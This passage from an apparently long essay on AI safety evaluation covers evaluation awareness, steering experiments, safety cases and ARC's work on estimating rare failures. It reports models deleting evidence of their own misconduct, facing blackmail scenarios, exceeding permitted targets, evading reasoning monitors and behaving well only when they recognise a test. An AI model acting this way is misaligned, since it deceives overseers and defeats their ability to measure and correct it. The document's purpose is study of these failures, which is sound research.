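| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in more than 40% of the research sabotage scenarios, so steering closed very little of the gap between it and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the newer model had really improved. It draws the same conclusion from the early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which misbehaved more under steering than the final version did and in some cases more than Claude Sonnet 4. But in the early version, almost all the vectors eliminated stated awareness of being tested. If the final version recognised tests more firmly, the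 same vectors may have been too weak to show how it would act without that recognition.

### What the 8% measures

Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in 8 of 100 invented scenarios while researchers altered its activations in one particular way. Sampling error alone makes that 8% compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 4% to 15%, so the data can't show that the steered model behaved better than Claude Sonnet 4, whose rate was 11%. The 8% is also the highest result from 14 steering vectors, and the highest of many noisy results tends to exceed its true value. If every vector had a true rate of 5% and the results were independent, at least one would reach 8% about 85% of the time.

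A developer would like to know how often the model would misbehave in these scenarios if it believed they were real. If the steering is too weak, the model still recognises some of the tests, and the measured rate will be too low. Suppose the steered model still recognises 40% of the tests and never misbehaves in those. If it misbehaves in 8% of all the tests, then it misbehaves in $0.08 / 0.6$, or about 13%, of the tests it doesn't recognise. To make this correction, the developer has to know how often the steered model still recognises a test, including when it doesn't say so.

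Steering can also change more than the model's beliefs about tests. In one scenario, the model could delete files that showed its own misconduct, but it normally refused, without mentioning a test. When the researchers steered it away from "undergoing testing" and towards "having a conversation with a user", it carried out its routine tasks and then deleted the files. This suggests that unstated awareness of the test had contributed to the refusal. But the model deleted the files without any of the written reasoning that usually comes before such an act, and Anthropic acknowledges that the steering may have impaired its thinking.

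Another possible side effect is a loss of suspicion. A model needs to notice fake or suspicious content to recognise both tests and fraudulent requests from real users. If a vector suppresses both abilities, the steered model will be more gullible than the one Anthropic releases, and the steered rate will be too high. This would fit the results of longer automated audits, where steering mostly made the model more willing to follow harmful instructions and go along with leading scenarios. But it doesn't fit a case in which the model, with its feature for suspicious content suppressed, used private data for a task while writing that this broke the rules. Anthropic also considered whether the vectors might directly suppress ethical behaviour. It thought this less likely, because the prompts used to make them contained nothing about good or bad conduct, but couldn't rule it out.

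Stronger steering doesn't always produce more of the same effect. In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), Anthropic describes strengthening a feature for unsafe and risky code. In some settings, moderate steering made a harmful action more common, but stronger steering made the model refuse. A researcher who tried only one strength could have concluded either that the feature promoted the action or that it prevented it.

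Even a perfect answer for the 100 scenarios would not be a deployment rate, which also depends on how often agents face such temptations.

Researchers could check the method on models whose behaviour outside tests is already known. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes a project that trained models to act differently in tests. Steering such a model during a test would show which steering strength, if any, brings back its usual behaviour. Researchers would still have to assume that the same strength works on a model that learned to recognise tests by itself.

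### Which steps needed a magnitude

The audit relied mostly on qualitative knowledge. To choose the vectors, the researchers only had to know which features and prompts were related to tests or fiction. Their main conclusion was that recognising tests accounts for part of the model's good record. This claim is only about the direction of the effect, so it would still hold if the highest steered rate had been 5% or 15%. Anthropic reached it while saying it did not yet understand the mechanism. The model need not have been trying to fool anyone, since recognising a test may remind it of its ethical principles.

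To run the experiment, the researchers had to find a workable steering strength and match the size of the random features to that of the chosen ones. They could do both by measurement and trial and error. To present 8% as a corrected failure rate, they would also have needed to know how much awareness of the test the steering left in place and how much else it changed.

In a further experiment, the researchers ran the early version of the model ten times on each of the 100 scenarios and set aside the runs in which it said it was in a test. In the remaining runs, the activity of the four features that had grown during training predicted misbehaviour only slightly better than chance. The researchers therefore had causal evidence that suppressing such features could make misbehaviour more likely, but they could barely use the features to predict when the model would misbehave.

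### Measuring awareness that a model doesn't state

To correct a measured rate, a developer needs to know how often the model recognises a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried to measure this in Claude Opus 4.6 with natural language autoencoders, which turn activations into written descriptions. They generated descriptions at 50 random tokens from the model's side of each transcript, and counted the model as recognising the test if a grading model found that any description referred to one. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grading model on 97% of them.

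By this measure, the model was aware of being tested in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 tests. On 7 of those 10, it never said so. In one scenario, the model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced. It declined without mentioning a test, but a description of its activations read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

Nobody can observe what the model really believed, so the researchers checked whether the measure rose and fell when it should:

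- They compared tests with real use. The measure flagged only 2 of 50 real coding sessions, and both were conversations about designing tests.
- They steered the model towards or away from the idea that it was in a test. The measure rose or fell as expected on all six tests they tried. In three other tests where the unsteered model had shown some awareness, the measure fell steadily as they increased the strength.
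- They rewrote the prompts of 11 tests to make them more realistic. The measure fell or stayed the same on every test, though several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

The steering check is the weakest of these, because a steering vector might add or remove whatever the autoencoder describes as a test without changing what the model believes. The other checks don't have this problem, but they only show that the measure changes in the right direction. On the blackmail test, the measure was lower than the share of transcripts where the model openly said it was being tested, so it must have missed some cases.

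The percentages also depend on the number of tokens sampled, which is an arbitrary choice. If 1% of a transcript's tokens have descriptions that mention a test, and the tokens are independent, a sample of 50 will include at least one of them 39% of the time. This would be 10% for a sample of 10 and 63% for a sample of 100. A developer therefore can't use the measure as $r$ in the formula.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also suggest a black-box alternative, which is to ask the model afterwards whether the transcript came from a test. The answer might reflect what the model believed at the time, but the model might also have put the clues together only when asked, and a deceptive model could lie.

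### Later models

Anthropic used both reading and steering on Claude Mythos Preview. In automated audits, the researchers had an autoencoder describe the model's activations just before each reply, leaving out transcripts that openly mentioned testing or monitoring. They found evaluation awareness in 7.6% of the replies, mostly unstated, and ambiguous signs in another 9.4%. Of the whole audit conversations, 28.7% contained some unstated awareness. In internal coding sessions, they found evaluation awareness in only 7 of about 2,700 replies.

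This difference changes the size of any correction. Suppose that recognising a test prevents all misbehaviour and that the model never mistakes real use for a test. If recognition affects only the reply in which it appears, the real rate of misbehaviour is about 1.08 times the measured one. If it affects the whole conversation, the real rate is about 1.4 times the measured one. The descriptions aren't enough to determine which is right. A probe for evaluation awareness didn't help much either, because it was noisy and agreed only weakly with the descriptions.

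For the steering experiment, the researchers made three vectors from pairs of prompts about being tested, being monitored, and behaving differently when observed. The control vectors were better matched than those in the 2025 audit. They came from pairs of similarly built sentences on unrelated subjects, such as a train arriving at or leaving a station. The researchers set the steering strength at a tenth of the average size of the activations in the model's middle layer, roughly the most they could use without producing odd or garbled text.

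Steering against awareness moderately increased misbehaviour, mainly cooperation with users who wanted to do harm. Scores for deception rose slightly, but no transcript scored above 4 out of 10, and power-seeking and self-preservation changed little. The steered model still misbehaved less than Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did without steering. These results come from an early version of the model. In the same system card, Anthropic reports that the effects of individual features often changed as training continued, so a steering strength chosen for one version may not suit the next.

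The two-state formula may be too simple. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) covers not only test recognition but any reasoning by a model about how someone might grade, reward or monitor it. While OpenAI was training o3 to be more capable, before any safety training, the share of alignment-test runs in which the model explicitly mentioned such tests rose from 2% to 20.6%. But o3 often mixed up training, testing and monitoring, and OpenAI found it hard to say which situation the model believed it was in. A model can also recognise a test but misjudge what the testers want. A steering vector for "this is a test" might not change a model's concern about hidden monitors.

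OpenAI's results also suggest that the sign of the bias can differ between tests. In one test, o3 learned that scoring too well would stop its developers from releasing it. Between the end of capability training and release, reasoning about grading and oversight rose from 23.5% to 54.5% of runs, and misbehaviour rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. In another test, which pressured the model to falsify records, such reasoning fell from 54.9% to 2.7% and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI couldn't yet tell whether the second result meant that the model had acquired better motives or had merely stopped writing about oversight.

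A more recent rate of zero raises the same doubt as the one for Claude Sonnet 4.5. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a test of whether a model facing a very hard task will go beyond the target it has permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in none. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* points out that GPT-6 Astra reasoned about its grading in at least half of the runs. Excluding those runs would leave the rate at zero, but the model may have recognised the test in the others too. A later addition to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

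Evaluation awareness has continued to increase. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 was much more likely than earlier models to mention being tested, and that its activations largely distinguished tests from real use, though the effects on its behaviour had so far been modest. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) as finding more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra. In some tests, that model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Discarding trials in which models mention a test becomes a weaker safeguard as models reveal less in their reasoning.

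### What each position can claim

The Sonnet 4.5 audit is a good example for people who think qualitative knowledge is enough, and Google DeepMind's interpretability team uses it as one. Anthropic's researchers didn't know the circuit behind evaluation awareness, but they showed that the model got a perfect score partly because it recognised the test. This gives a developer reason to distrust the score and build better tests, whether the steered rate is 3% or 9%, but the developer can't work out the correct score from it.

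Steering and reading activations added something that counting behaviour alone didn't provide, although these experiments also relied on behavioural testing. Every misbehaviour rate came from counting what a model did, and the first warning was behavioural too, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 said in most of the scenarios that they looked like tests. More realistic tests, which Anthropic recommends, also reduce the bias without any steering. But developers still need invented scenarios for rare dangers, and in those a behavioural test can't easily show whether a model has recognised the test without saying so.

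These cases give only indirect support to the view that safety needs numbers derived from mechanisms. Neither counting nor steering has closed the gap they show between a steered rate and a deployment rate, but no mechanistic estimate has closed it either. Such an estimate could have the same bias. If a model recognises a set of test prompts and behaves well on all of them, a perfect calculation from its weights will give a failure rate of zero for those prompts. To avoid this, researchers would have to calculate the rate for the inputs the model receives in real use, using a description of those inputs that includes the rare situations they are worried about.

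## What safety cases ask of interpretability

Engineers have long written safety cases for equipment whose failure could kill people. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) takes its definition of the term from a Ministry of Defence standard. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) proposes that AI developers use them to decide whether to train or release a model. The developer names unacceptable outcomes, then breaks the claim that the model won't cause them into smaller claims that evidence can support. A developer might argue that the model can't cause a catastrophe, that safeguards would prevent it from causing one, that it can be trusted even though it could do harm, or, for much more powerful systems, that credible AI advisers judge it safe.

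### How a case is built

Suppose a bank wants a model to answer questions about documents that customers upload. Some documents will contain bad financial advice, which the model might adopt through in-context learning. The top claim in the bank's safety case is that harmful advice reaches a customer in fewer than one in 100,000 conversations. The bank has to set this acceptable level of risk by judging how much harm is tolerable, because facts about the model can't settle that.

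The bank supports the top claim with two sub-claims:

- The model gives harmful advice in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations.
- A filter stops at least 99% of that advice.

Together they give $\frac{1}{1{,}000} \times \frac{1}{100}$, or one in 100,000. As evidence, the bank could show that 3,000 trial conversations contained no harmful advice and that the filter caught all 300 harmful answers it was tested on.

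The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble real conversations and that the 300 answers resemble the harmful ones the model will give. If an untested kind of document made the model give bad advice every time, in wording the filter didn't recognise, both figures would be wrong.

### The argument for mechanistic magnitudes

The main reason for thinking that a safety case needs numbers derived from mechanisms is that it has to cover documents the model hasn't been tested on, since nobody can try every input before release. Failure rates measured on other inputs can't be assumed to apply to these documents. Knowing only whether a mechanism raises or lowers the failure rate doesn't put a limit on that rate. On this view, the developer has to calculate the size of the effect from the model's internal structure.

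The first step is true, but most untested inputs resemble tested ones, and only new kinds of input are a problem. If the trials are a random sample of real conversations, they support a claim about all conversations of that sort, including untested ones. The bank can also narrow the setting, for instance by accepting only its own forms.

The second step can be made exact. Let $T(x)$ be the share of the test made up of input $x$, $U(x)$ its share of real use, and $f(x)$ the chance that the model fails on it. If no input is more than $k$ times as common in use as in the test, then

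$$\sum_x U(x)\,f(x) \;\le\; k \sum_x T(x)\,f(x)$$

so the failure rate in use is at most $k$ times the rate in the test. With 3,000 clean trials and $k = 5$, the upper bound rises from one in 1,000 to one in 200. Nobody has to understand the model to use this result, but the developer has to know $k$, and no finite $k$ will do for an input that never appears in the test. The result also fails if the model recognises tests, because $f(x)$ then differs between testing and use.

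Developers can also support a safety case with an argument that isn't mechanistic. Anthropic argues that because people have used its earlier models widely without seeing signs of a consistent dangerous goal, a similar model trained in a similar way is unlikely to have one. This argument weakens as models change. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) gives it less weight for Claude Mythos Preview than for earlier models because the jump in capability was larger.

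The third step is true of knowledge about direction, but some qualitative knowledge does give a bound. A model can't copy advice from a document that never enters its prompt. In a standard language model, later tokens can't affect the prediction of earlier ones, whatever the weights are. These facts follow from the system's design, so we can rely on them without measuring anything. Mechanisms that arise in training rarely give such bounds. An induction head may be one of several routes by which a model picks up bad advice, so disabling it may not stop the model from doing so.

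### Several arguments and no overall number

A developer might not need a bound if it combines arguments that would each be too weak alone. Anthropic originally planned to argue that its model couldn't commit catastrophic sabotage, that it wouldn't try, and that staff would notice and intervene if it tried. If each argument had a one in ten chance of being wrong and the errors were independent, the chance of all three being wrong would be one in 1,000.

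Bowman (2025) explains in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* why Anthropic gave up this plan. Without monitoring, current models could already do a fair amount of harm. Bowman was fairly convinced that they had no lasting malign intentions, but couldn't rule out that something in the context might, in rare cases, push a model out of its normal persona. And no leading developer had all the infrastructure needed for a compelling argument about intervention. Anthropic instead defended a few dozen small claims and used them to assess each of nine pathways to catastrophe.

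Combining arguments strengthens a safety case only to the extent that the arguments can fail independently. A model that was much better at deception than its developers believed could undermine three arguments at once by hiding its abilities, passing tests of its intentions and evading monitoring. If the chance of having such a model is 5%, the chance that all three arguments are wrong is at least 5%, even if each error looks unlikely on its own.

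A safety case can succeed without a numerical estimate of overall risk if that risk is clearly below the acceptable level under any reasonable reading of the evidence. When the risk is close to that level, the developer needs at least rough estimates of how strong each argument is and how much the arguments depend on one another. Tests on models with known faults could supply some of these estimates.

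### The ASL-4 interpretability sketch

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy defines AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter precautions for more capable models. In *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components* (2024), Roger Grosse of Anthropic gave hypothetical examples of how a developer might argue that a model at the fourth level would not commit sabotage. One example relied on interpretability.

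Its central claim was that the model couldn't sabotage the organisation or undermine oversight without activating features that Anthropic was monitoring. Researchers would use sparse autoencoders or a similar tool to find "features of high concern", such as one for the intent to carry out a harmful plan. If these activated more than a handful of times in use, Anthropic would withdraw the model and go back to a weaker one. To test the method, one team would train models to misbehave secretly and another would try to catch them.

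With this design, Anthropic would need to know two rates, though not how often the model attempts sabotage. The first is the rate of false alarms. If a handful means five and the model has a billion conversations, a rate above five per billion would force Anthropic to withdraw a harmless model. The second is the share of sabotage attempts that activate the features, which must be 100% for the central claim to hold.

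Researchers could look for evidence of that share by switching off a feature in models trained to misbehave. If the misbehaviour stopped, the feature was necessary in those models, but another model might misbehave in the same way without it. Researchers could also test the monitor on models trained to commit sabotage and count how many it catches. Catching 20 out of 20 would show, with 95% confidence, a detection rate of at least 86%. If every detection prevented the harm, the monitor would reduce the risk at least sevenfold. That is valuable, but it falls well short of showing that the model cannot commit sabotage undetected. Showing a rate of 99% would take about 300 test models without a miss, and the result would apply only to models of the same sort.

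*Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill's Shortform* discusses the difficulty of finding features linked to catastrophic behaviour. These features must almost never activate in ordinary use, but sparse autoencoders generally learn only features that occur in the data. Researchers could tell the model to behave badly, but a safe model should refuse to do anything catastrophic even when told to. Researchers could instead record the model's activations on transcripts of harmful behaviour that it didn't produce.

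Another option is to start with milder features, such as a deception feature found when a model lies harmlessly while playing a shady car salesman. That feature might also activate when the model vouches for code that contains a backdoor. All these approaches assume that a feature found in one setting will work in another. Goldowsky-Dill thinks researchers could gather enough evidence to consider this likely, but would struggle to become highly confident.

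A reply defending the sketch agrees that finding the features is an open problem. It suggests that a combination of features might work better than any single one, such as a sign of harmful intent with no sign that the thoughts belong to a fictional character. Grosse also assumed that a model couldn't work out how to disguise its activations without a training signal, and noted that a real safety case would have to justify this assumption. The document concedes that "none of the sketches presented here fully succeeds in addressing the sabotage risk".

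This case depends on a model's internals, but researchers would get all the rates it needs by running models and counting. They would need a mechanistic argument only to establish the stronger claim that a model cannot carry out sabotage without using the features.

### Listing everything in the model

Google DeepMind's 2025 account of understanding-based safety cases discusses arguments that a model is safe based on knowledge of how it works. One idea it covers is enumerative safety, in which researchers would list a model's features and show that none is dangerous. If the list were complete and correct, this argument might seem to need no magnitudes, because the model would have no dangerous features to cause harm.

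But researchers have no list like that, because sparse autoencoders leave part of the activations unexplained. The labels can also be wrong. Even if 99.9% of a million features were labelled correctly, 1,000 would be mislabelled.

Features that are harmless alone can also be dangerous in combination. Knowledge of chemistry, skill at planning and willingness to follow instructions are all useful, but together they might help someone make a weapon. A million features form about 500 billion pairs, not counting larger groups. To dismiss most of these combinations without checking them, researchers would have to show that the features interact too weakly to matter. They would also have to show that the unexplained part of the activations is too small to change the model's behaviour. Both claims are quantitative, so a safety case based on listing features can avoid numbers only if the list omits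 no feature or combination.

Enumerative safety depends on near-complete understanding of a model, which DeepMind's interpretability team no longer pursues. The team can still use partial knowledge to find problems.

### Anthropic's first risk report

Anthropic has committed to writing an "affirmative case" for future models above a certain level of capability. The case must identify the most immediate risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explain how Anthropic has reduced them to acceptable levels. In October 2025 the company published a trial version for Claude Opus 4, which was not capable enough to require one.

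In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) explain that they called it a risk report because they were describing the risk as they saw it, not claiming to have reached a level of risk fixed in advance. Bowman adds that in other industries "safety case" often implies rigorous methods based on decades of failure statistics, which AI safety doesn't yet have.

The evidence about Opus 4's alignment was almost entirely behavioural. It included well over a dozen kinds of tests and red-teaming, hundreds of hours of human testing, and monitoring of the model in use. Anthropic (2025) states that it did not use interpretability tools "in any significant way", so none of the numbers in its alignment assessment came from analysing the model's internal mechanisms. Anthropic expected such tools to give firmer assurance in future against models that deliberately undermine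 tests.

Anthropic concluded that Opus 4 was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across conversations, though it might do something clearly misaligned in rare, isolated contexts. Anthropic judged the risk of sabotage contributing to a later catastrophe to be very low but not completely negligible. It thought the pathways to such a catastrophe were too poorly understood for the team to agree on "a precise probabilistic estimate of risk".

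An internal team and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, both reviewed the argument. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) drew on evidence that Anthropic had not made public. Both reviews endorsed the stated level of risk while doubting parts of the argument. Their agreement is reassuring, but it is hard to know how closely they agreed, because two reviewers can both call a risk very low when one means a 1 in 100 chance and the other means 1 in 100,000.

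### Internal evidence in the 2026 reports

Interpretability played a larger part in Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. Researchers spent several person-weeks on an open-ended investigation of the model's internals. They also ran most of the tests underlying the report's argument both with and without steering vectors meant to stop the model from believing it was being tested.

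Anthropic thought it likely, though not certain, that the investigation would have caught a misaligned goal that was active in a broad variety of contexts. It did not think the investigation was likely to catch context-dependent misalignment, in which a model adopts a dangerous goal only in a narrow set of situations, unless the researchers had studied those situations. In-context learning makes this gap worrying, because unusual material in a prompt could trigger such a goal. Anthropic assumed that rare forms of context-dependent misalignment might exist undiscovered, and relied on the model's limited abilities and other safeguards to contain them.

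Anthropic gave no detection rate for the internal investigation. Its figures for how well audits work came from behavioural tests on models with known faults. In one exercise, an automated auditor identified the odd behaviour in 7 of 10 models that researchers had instructed to behave strangely. With so few models, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from about 35% to 93%. In another exercise, the auditor always rated four subtly misaligned models as worse than their comparison models. A short manual review found highly concerning deception in all four, but also found concerning behaviour, to a lesser degree, in the comparison models.

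The report also describes scores that Claude Opus 4.5 gave, at Anthropic's request, to the new model's training environments. It rated each environment from 0 to 100 for how likely it was to encourage power-seeking or attempts to influence the wider world. No environment that Opus 4.5 managed to score got more than 18. These scores are another model's judgements, not measurements of risk, and nobody has established how often a model trained in an environment that scored 18 goes on to seek power.

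Anthropic rated how much reassurance the model's lack of any tendency to cause harm gave for each of eight pathways to catastrophe. The rating was strong for three and moderate for five. METR (2026) describes these ratings as estimates of the strength of each mitigating factor, but they don't correspond to stated probabilities. Anthropic said that it did not understand the model's internal states well enough to reach a definitive assessment from them alone, and compared this to neuroscience, which can't yet rule out deception in people. It again judged the overall risk to be very low but not negligible.

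In April 2026, Anthropic organised its assessment of Claude Mythos Preview around two questions: would the model attempt a harmful action, and would the attempt succeed? In probabilities, this is

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{attempt}) \times P(\text{success} \mid \text{attempt})$$

Anthropic stated the overall result in words, judging the risk very low but higher than for previous models. This compares the risk across models but does not set a bound on it. The probability of harm is the product of two factors, so vagueness in each makes the result vaguer still. If each factor could be anywhere from 1% to 10%, the probability of harm could be anywhere from one in 10,000 to one in 100. White-box evidence played a supporting role in the argument from earlier models, where Anthropic wrote that the "limited amount" of such work it had done on recent models further reassured it.

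Anthropic's August 2026 risk report came closer to a calculation. It divided expected harm into terms for misalignment that was known, unknown but pervasive, or unknown and context-dependent, and split these terms into factors. But it rated the factors in words such as "low" and "somewhat low". Many ratings relied on the claim that the models probably could not undermine oversight secretly. Without that claim, the absence of warning signs would be much weaker evidence that the models were safe.

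Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* quotes Anthropic's definition of misalignment, which treats it as a hidden property of a computation. A reasonable person who fully understood the computation would judge whether it was misaligned, perhaps using interpretability tools "that may not currently exist". By this definition, a model can be misaligned even when its output looks harmless. Anthropic was therefore estimating the risk from something it could not measure directly.

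The August report also raised its estimate of overall risk from very low to low. Anthropic later attributed this to greater uncertainty after models misbehaved during cybersecurity tests. It didn't mention any measurement of the models' internals in its explanation.

### Whether the standard is too high

One objection to requiring mechanistic estimates is that no current method, including ARC's, can produce them for a large model. If regulators required them, every leading model would fail, including ones that other evidence suggests are safe, so regulators couldn't use the requirement to tell careful developers from careless ones.

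Writing a case without these numbers can also make models safer. Bowman says the work on Opus 4 showed Anthropic where to direct its efforts. His examples include an interpretability method that could make part of the argument much stronger, and a file-permissions problem that mattered for two or three of the pathways but that nobody had been tracking.

Someone who wants quantitative predictions can accept all this and still object that a lower standard changes what the case proves. With a justified bound, a developer can say that the failure rate will stay below a stated level. Without one, the developer can say that a careful team looked for dangerous goals in many ways, didn't find any, and would probably have noticed a consistent one. That may be reason enough to release a model, but a regulator whose limit is one catastrophe in a million model-years couldn't use it to determine whether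 the model complies. The reason also becomes weaker as models get better at hiding things.

The objection is strongest for context-dependent misalignment. Broad testing and experience with similar models are decent evidence against a goal that affects most of what a model does. For a goal that only an unusual prompt would trigger, Anthropic's reports rely mainly on the expectation that such prompts are rare and that safeguards will limit the damage. To replace that expectation with a bound on the risk, a developer has to rule out the triggering prompts, show that the safeguards work even when the model adopts the goal, or calculate how often such prompts will change its behaviour. Only the last option requires a number derived from the model's mechanisms, and only if sampling can't supply it.

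## Estimating failure rates from a model's weights

ARC hopes to calculate how often a model will fail, including on prompts too rare to turn up in any test. ARC's *Competing with sampling* sets up the problem with a model $M$, which turns an input $x$ into an output $M(x)$, and a probability distribution $D$ over inputs. A catastrophe detector $C$ takes an output and returns 1 if it is catastrophic and 0 if it isn't. The quantity to estimate is

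$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}[C(M(x))]$$

This is the average of $C(M(x))$ over inputs drawn from $D$. Since $C$ is always 0 or 1, the average is the probability of a catastrophe on a random input.

The detector could be a group of AI models that investigates each output at length. It may take much longer to run than $M$, which could make it impractical to run on every output after release.

### Replacing samples with structure

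Suppose $C$ reports a catastrophe only when an output meets three conditions, and someone who understands $M$, $C$ and $D$ can tell that the conditions are independent. If each holds for one output in a million, the probability of a catastrophe is $10^{-6} \times 10^{-6} \times 10^{-6} = 10^{-18}$. Observing a catastrophe by direct sampling would take about $10^{18}$ runs, while estimating the three conditions separately would take about three million.

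With those numbers of runs, a researcher would expect to see roughly one case of each event. With a million runs per condition, there is a 75% chance that at least one condition never occurs, which would make the estimate zero. A hundred million runs per condition would reduce the typical error to about 17%, and that is still a tiny fraction of the number direct sampling would need.

The saving depends entirely on the three conditions being independent. Suppose that one prompt in ten million contains a phrase that makes all three hold. Each condition still holds on about one prompt in a million, because the phrase accounts for only a tenth of the prompts on which it holds. But the probability of a catastrophe is at least one in ten million, which is 100 billion times the estimate that assumes independence.

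Sampling could reveal this correlation, since about a tenth of the outputs that met one condition would also meet the other two. But sampling would almost certainly miss a phrase that occurs in one prompt in a trillion, and that phrase would still make catastrophes a million times more likely than the estimate. To rule out such a phrase, a researcher has to show from the model's structure that nothing links the conditions.

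ARC gives a small example of a link that is visible in the structure. A logic circuit checks whether $x_1$ and $x_2$ are both 1 and whether $x_2$ and $x_3$ are both 1, and it outputs 1 if both checks pass. Each input is independently 1 half the time. Treating the two checks as independent gives an estimate of $1/4 \times 1/4 = 1/16$ for the probability that the circuit outputs 1. The true probability is $1/8$, because both checks use $x_2$. Anyone who notices this can correct the estimate without running the circuit.

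### What makes an estimate mechanistic

ARC calls an estimate "mechanistic" if, roughly, it follows deductively from the model's structure, without assuming that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. ARC has no formal definition of the term.

Suppose a function takes 20-bit inputs, of which there are about a million, and a simple analysis suggests that its average output is 0. A researcher tries 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would give an estimated average of 1. A mechanistic estimate would be about 0.0001, because it would include the 100 known outputs and keep the original estimate of 0 for all the others.

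This looks perverse, and if the function always returns 1, the mechanistic estimate is terrible. ARC replies that there must then be a short explanation of why the function always returns 1, and that this explanation, not the 100 examples, should change the estimate. The rule is meant for models that behave well in every test and badly elsewhere. Under it, a long run of good behaviour is no evidence about behaviour on other inputs, so a model can't lower its estimated failure rate by behaving well when it detects a test.

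*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (June 2026), by an ARC researcher, extends the rule to the model's parts. If two neurons are correlated on 100 samples, a mechanistic method can't extrapolate that correlation to other inputs. It may still run the model on random inputs, as long as it uses each result only for the input that produced it.

### The matching sampling principle

The expected squared error from averaging $N$ random samples is the variance of a single sample divided by $N$. ARC's matching sampling principle is the conjecture that every kind of network has a mechanistic estimator which, given a suitable explanation of the particular network, is at least as accurate on average as sampling with the same amount of computation, up to a constant factor.

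In symbols, $M_\theta(c, x)$ is the output of a network with weights $\theta$, with any catastrophe detector built in. Its input has two parts, a context $c$ and a remainder $x$. The explanation $\pi$ can be at most a constant multiple of the length of $\theta$. The estimator $\mathbb{G}$ may take about as long as $1/\varepsilon^2$ runs of the network, and has to satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}_c\left[\left(\mathbb{G}(\theta, \pi, c, \varepsilon) - \mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\right)^2\right] \le \varepsilon^2\, \mathbb{E}_c\left[\mathrm{Var}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\right]$$

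The left side is the estimator's squared error, averaged over contexts. The right side is the error from averaging $1/\varepsilon^2$ samples in each context.

The context $c$ prevents the explanation from simply stating the answer. If there were no context, the explanation could be "the failure rate is 0.3%", and the estimator could copy the figure. Instead, the estimator has to use the same explanation to produce a separate answer for each context. If $c$ has 100 bits, there are about $10^{30}$ contexts, far too many for an explanation of the permitted length to list the answers. For the bank's model, $c$ could be a document and $x$ the customer's question about it, so the estimator would have to use a single explanation to estimate the failure rate for any document.

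The estimator only has to be accurate on average over randomly chosen contexts. It could be badly wrong about a few of them, and an attacker might choose one of those. ARC thinks requiring accuracy in every context is too demanding, because a context could contain an arbitrary computer program.

A circuit with 100 input bits illustrates why ARC believes the conjecture. Suppose a simple analysis predicts that the circuit outputs 1 half the time, but the true figure is 49%. Noticing the difference takes about 10,000 samples. If the cause is structural, such as inputs shared between parts of the circuit, an explanation can include it. The difference could also be an accident, for example if only the first ten bits matter and the circuit happens to output 1 for 49% of their 1,024 combinations. The explanation then only has to identify those ten bits, and the estimator can run all 1,024 combinations.

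Even if the principle is true, it guarantees very little about rare events. When the true probability is $p$, the expected squared error from $N$ samples is about $p/N$. Always guessing zero gives a squared error of $p^2$, which is smaller whenever $p$ is below $1/N$. An estimator could therefore match the accuracy of a million samples on a one-in-a-billion catastrophe by answering zero, which is useless for safety. ARC expects that a method able to match sampling on every network would do much better than sampling on trained networks, because they have so much structure to exploit, but this doesn't follow from the principle.

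### Early tests on small transformers

ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, published in 2024 before ARC had formulated the principle, compares several ways of estimating low probabilities in transformers, the type of network behind most language models. The methods were tested on models with one, two and four layers. Each method estimated how often a model would choose a particular next token on random inputs, such as strings of hexadecimal characters or jumbled English words. For each of eight kinds of input, the researchers picked 256 target tokens with true probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method could use about as much computation as 65,000 runs of the model, so plain sampling would usually not produce the target even once.

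Two of the methods used importance sampling, as Angell and colleagues later did for harmful replies. They searched for inputs likely to produce the target, rather than steering the model. One raised the probability of individual tokens that tended to favour the target. The other took a random walk through whole inputs, so it could find combinations of tokens that favoured the target.

The researchers also tried extrapolating from activations. They recorded the model's final activations on $n$ random inputs, split each into two uncorrelated parts, and paired every first part with every second part. This gave $n^2$ artificial activations, or about four billion from 65,000 inputs. Their estimate was the share of these that would produce the target token. The method treats the two parts as independent, much as in the example with three conditions.

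Searching for inputs worked best, followed by extrapolating from activations, and both beat plain sampling. The random walk was the better search method on the larger models, probably because combinations of tokens matter more in them. The researchers adjusted each method's estimates with a fitted curve before scoring them, so the ranking doesn't show how accurate the raw estimates were.

The result is evidence against ARC's approach, at least for small models and simple behaviour. Importance sampling used the models' gradients, which show how small changes to an input affect the output, but didn't require an explanation of how the models worked.

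ARC replies that sometimes a search can't find any input that triggers the behaviour. For example, the cryptographic function SHA-256 turns any input into a scrambled string of 256 bits. Finding an input that gives a chosen string is practically impossible, but we can easily estimate the string's probability as $2^{-256}$ by treating the output as random. In his talk *Low probability estimation*, ARC's Jacob Hilton gave the example of a deceptive model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. If developers can't fake the evidence the model relies on, they can't make the model misbehave in a test.

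### Wide networks with random weights

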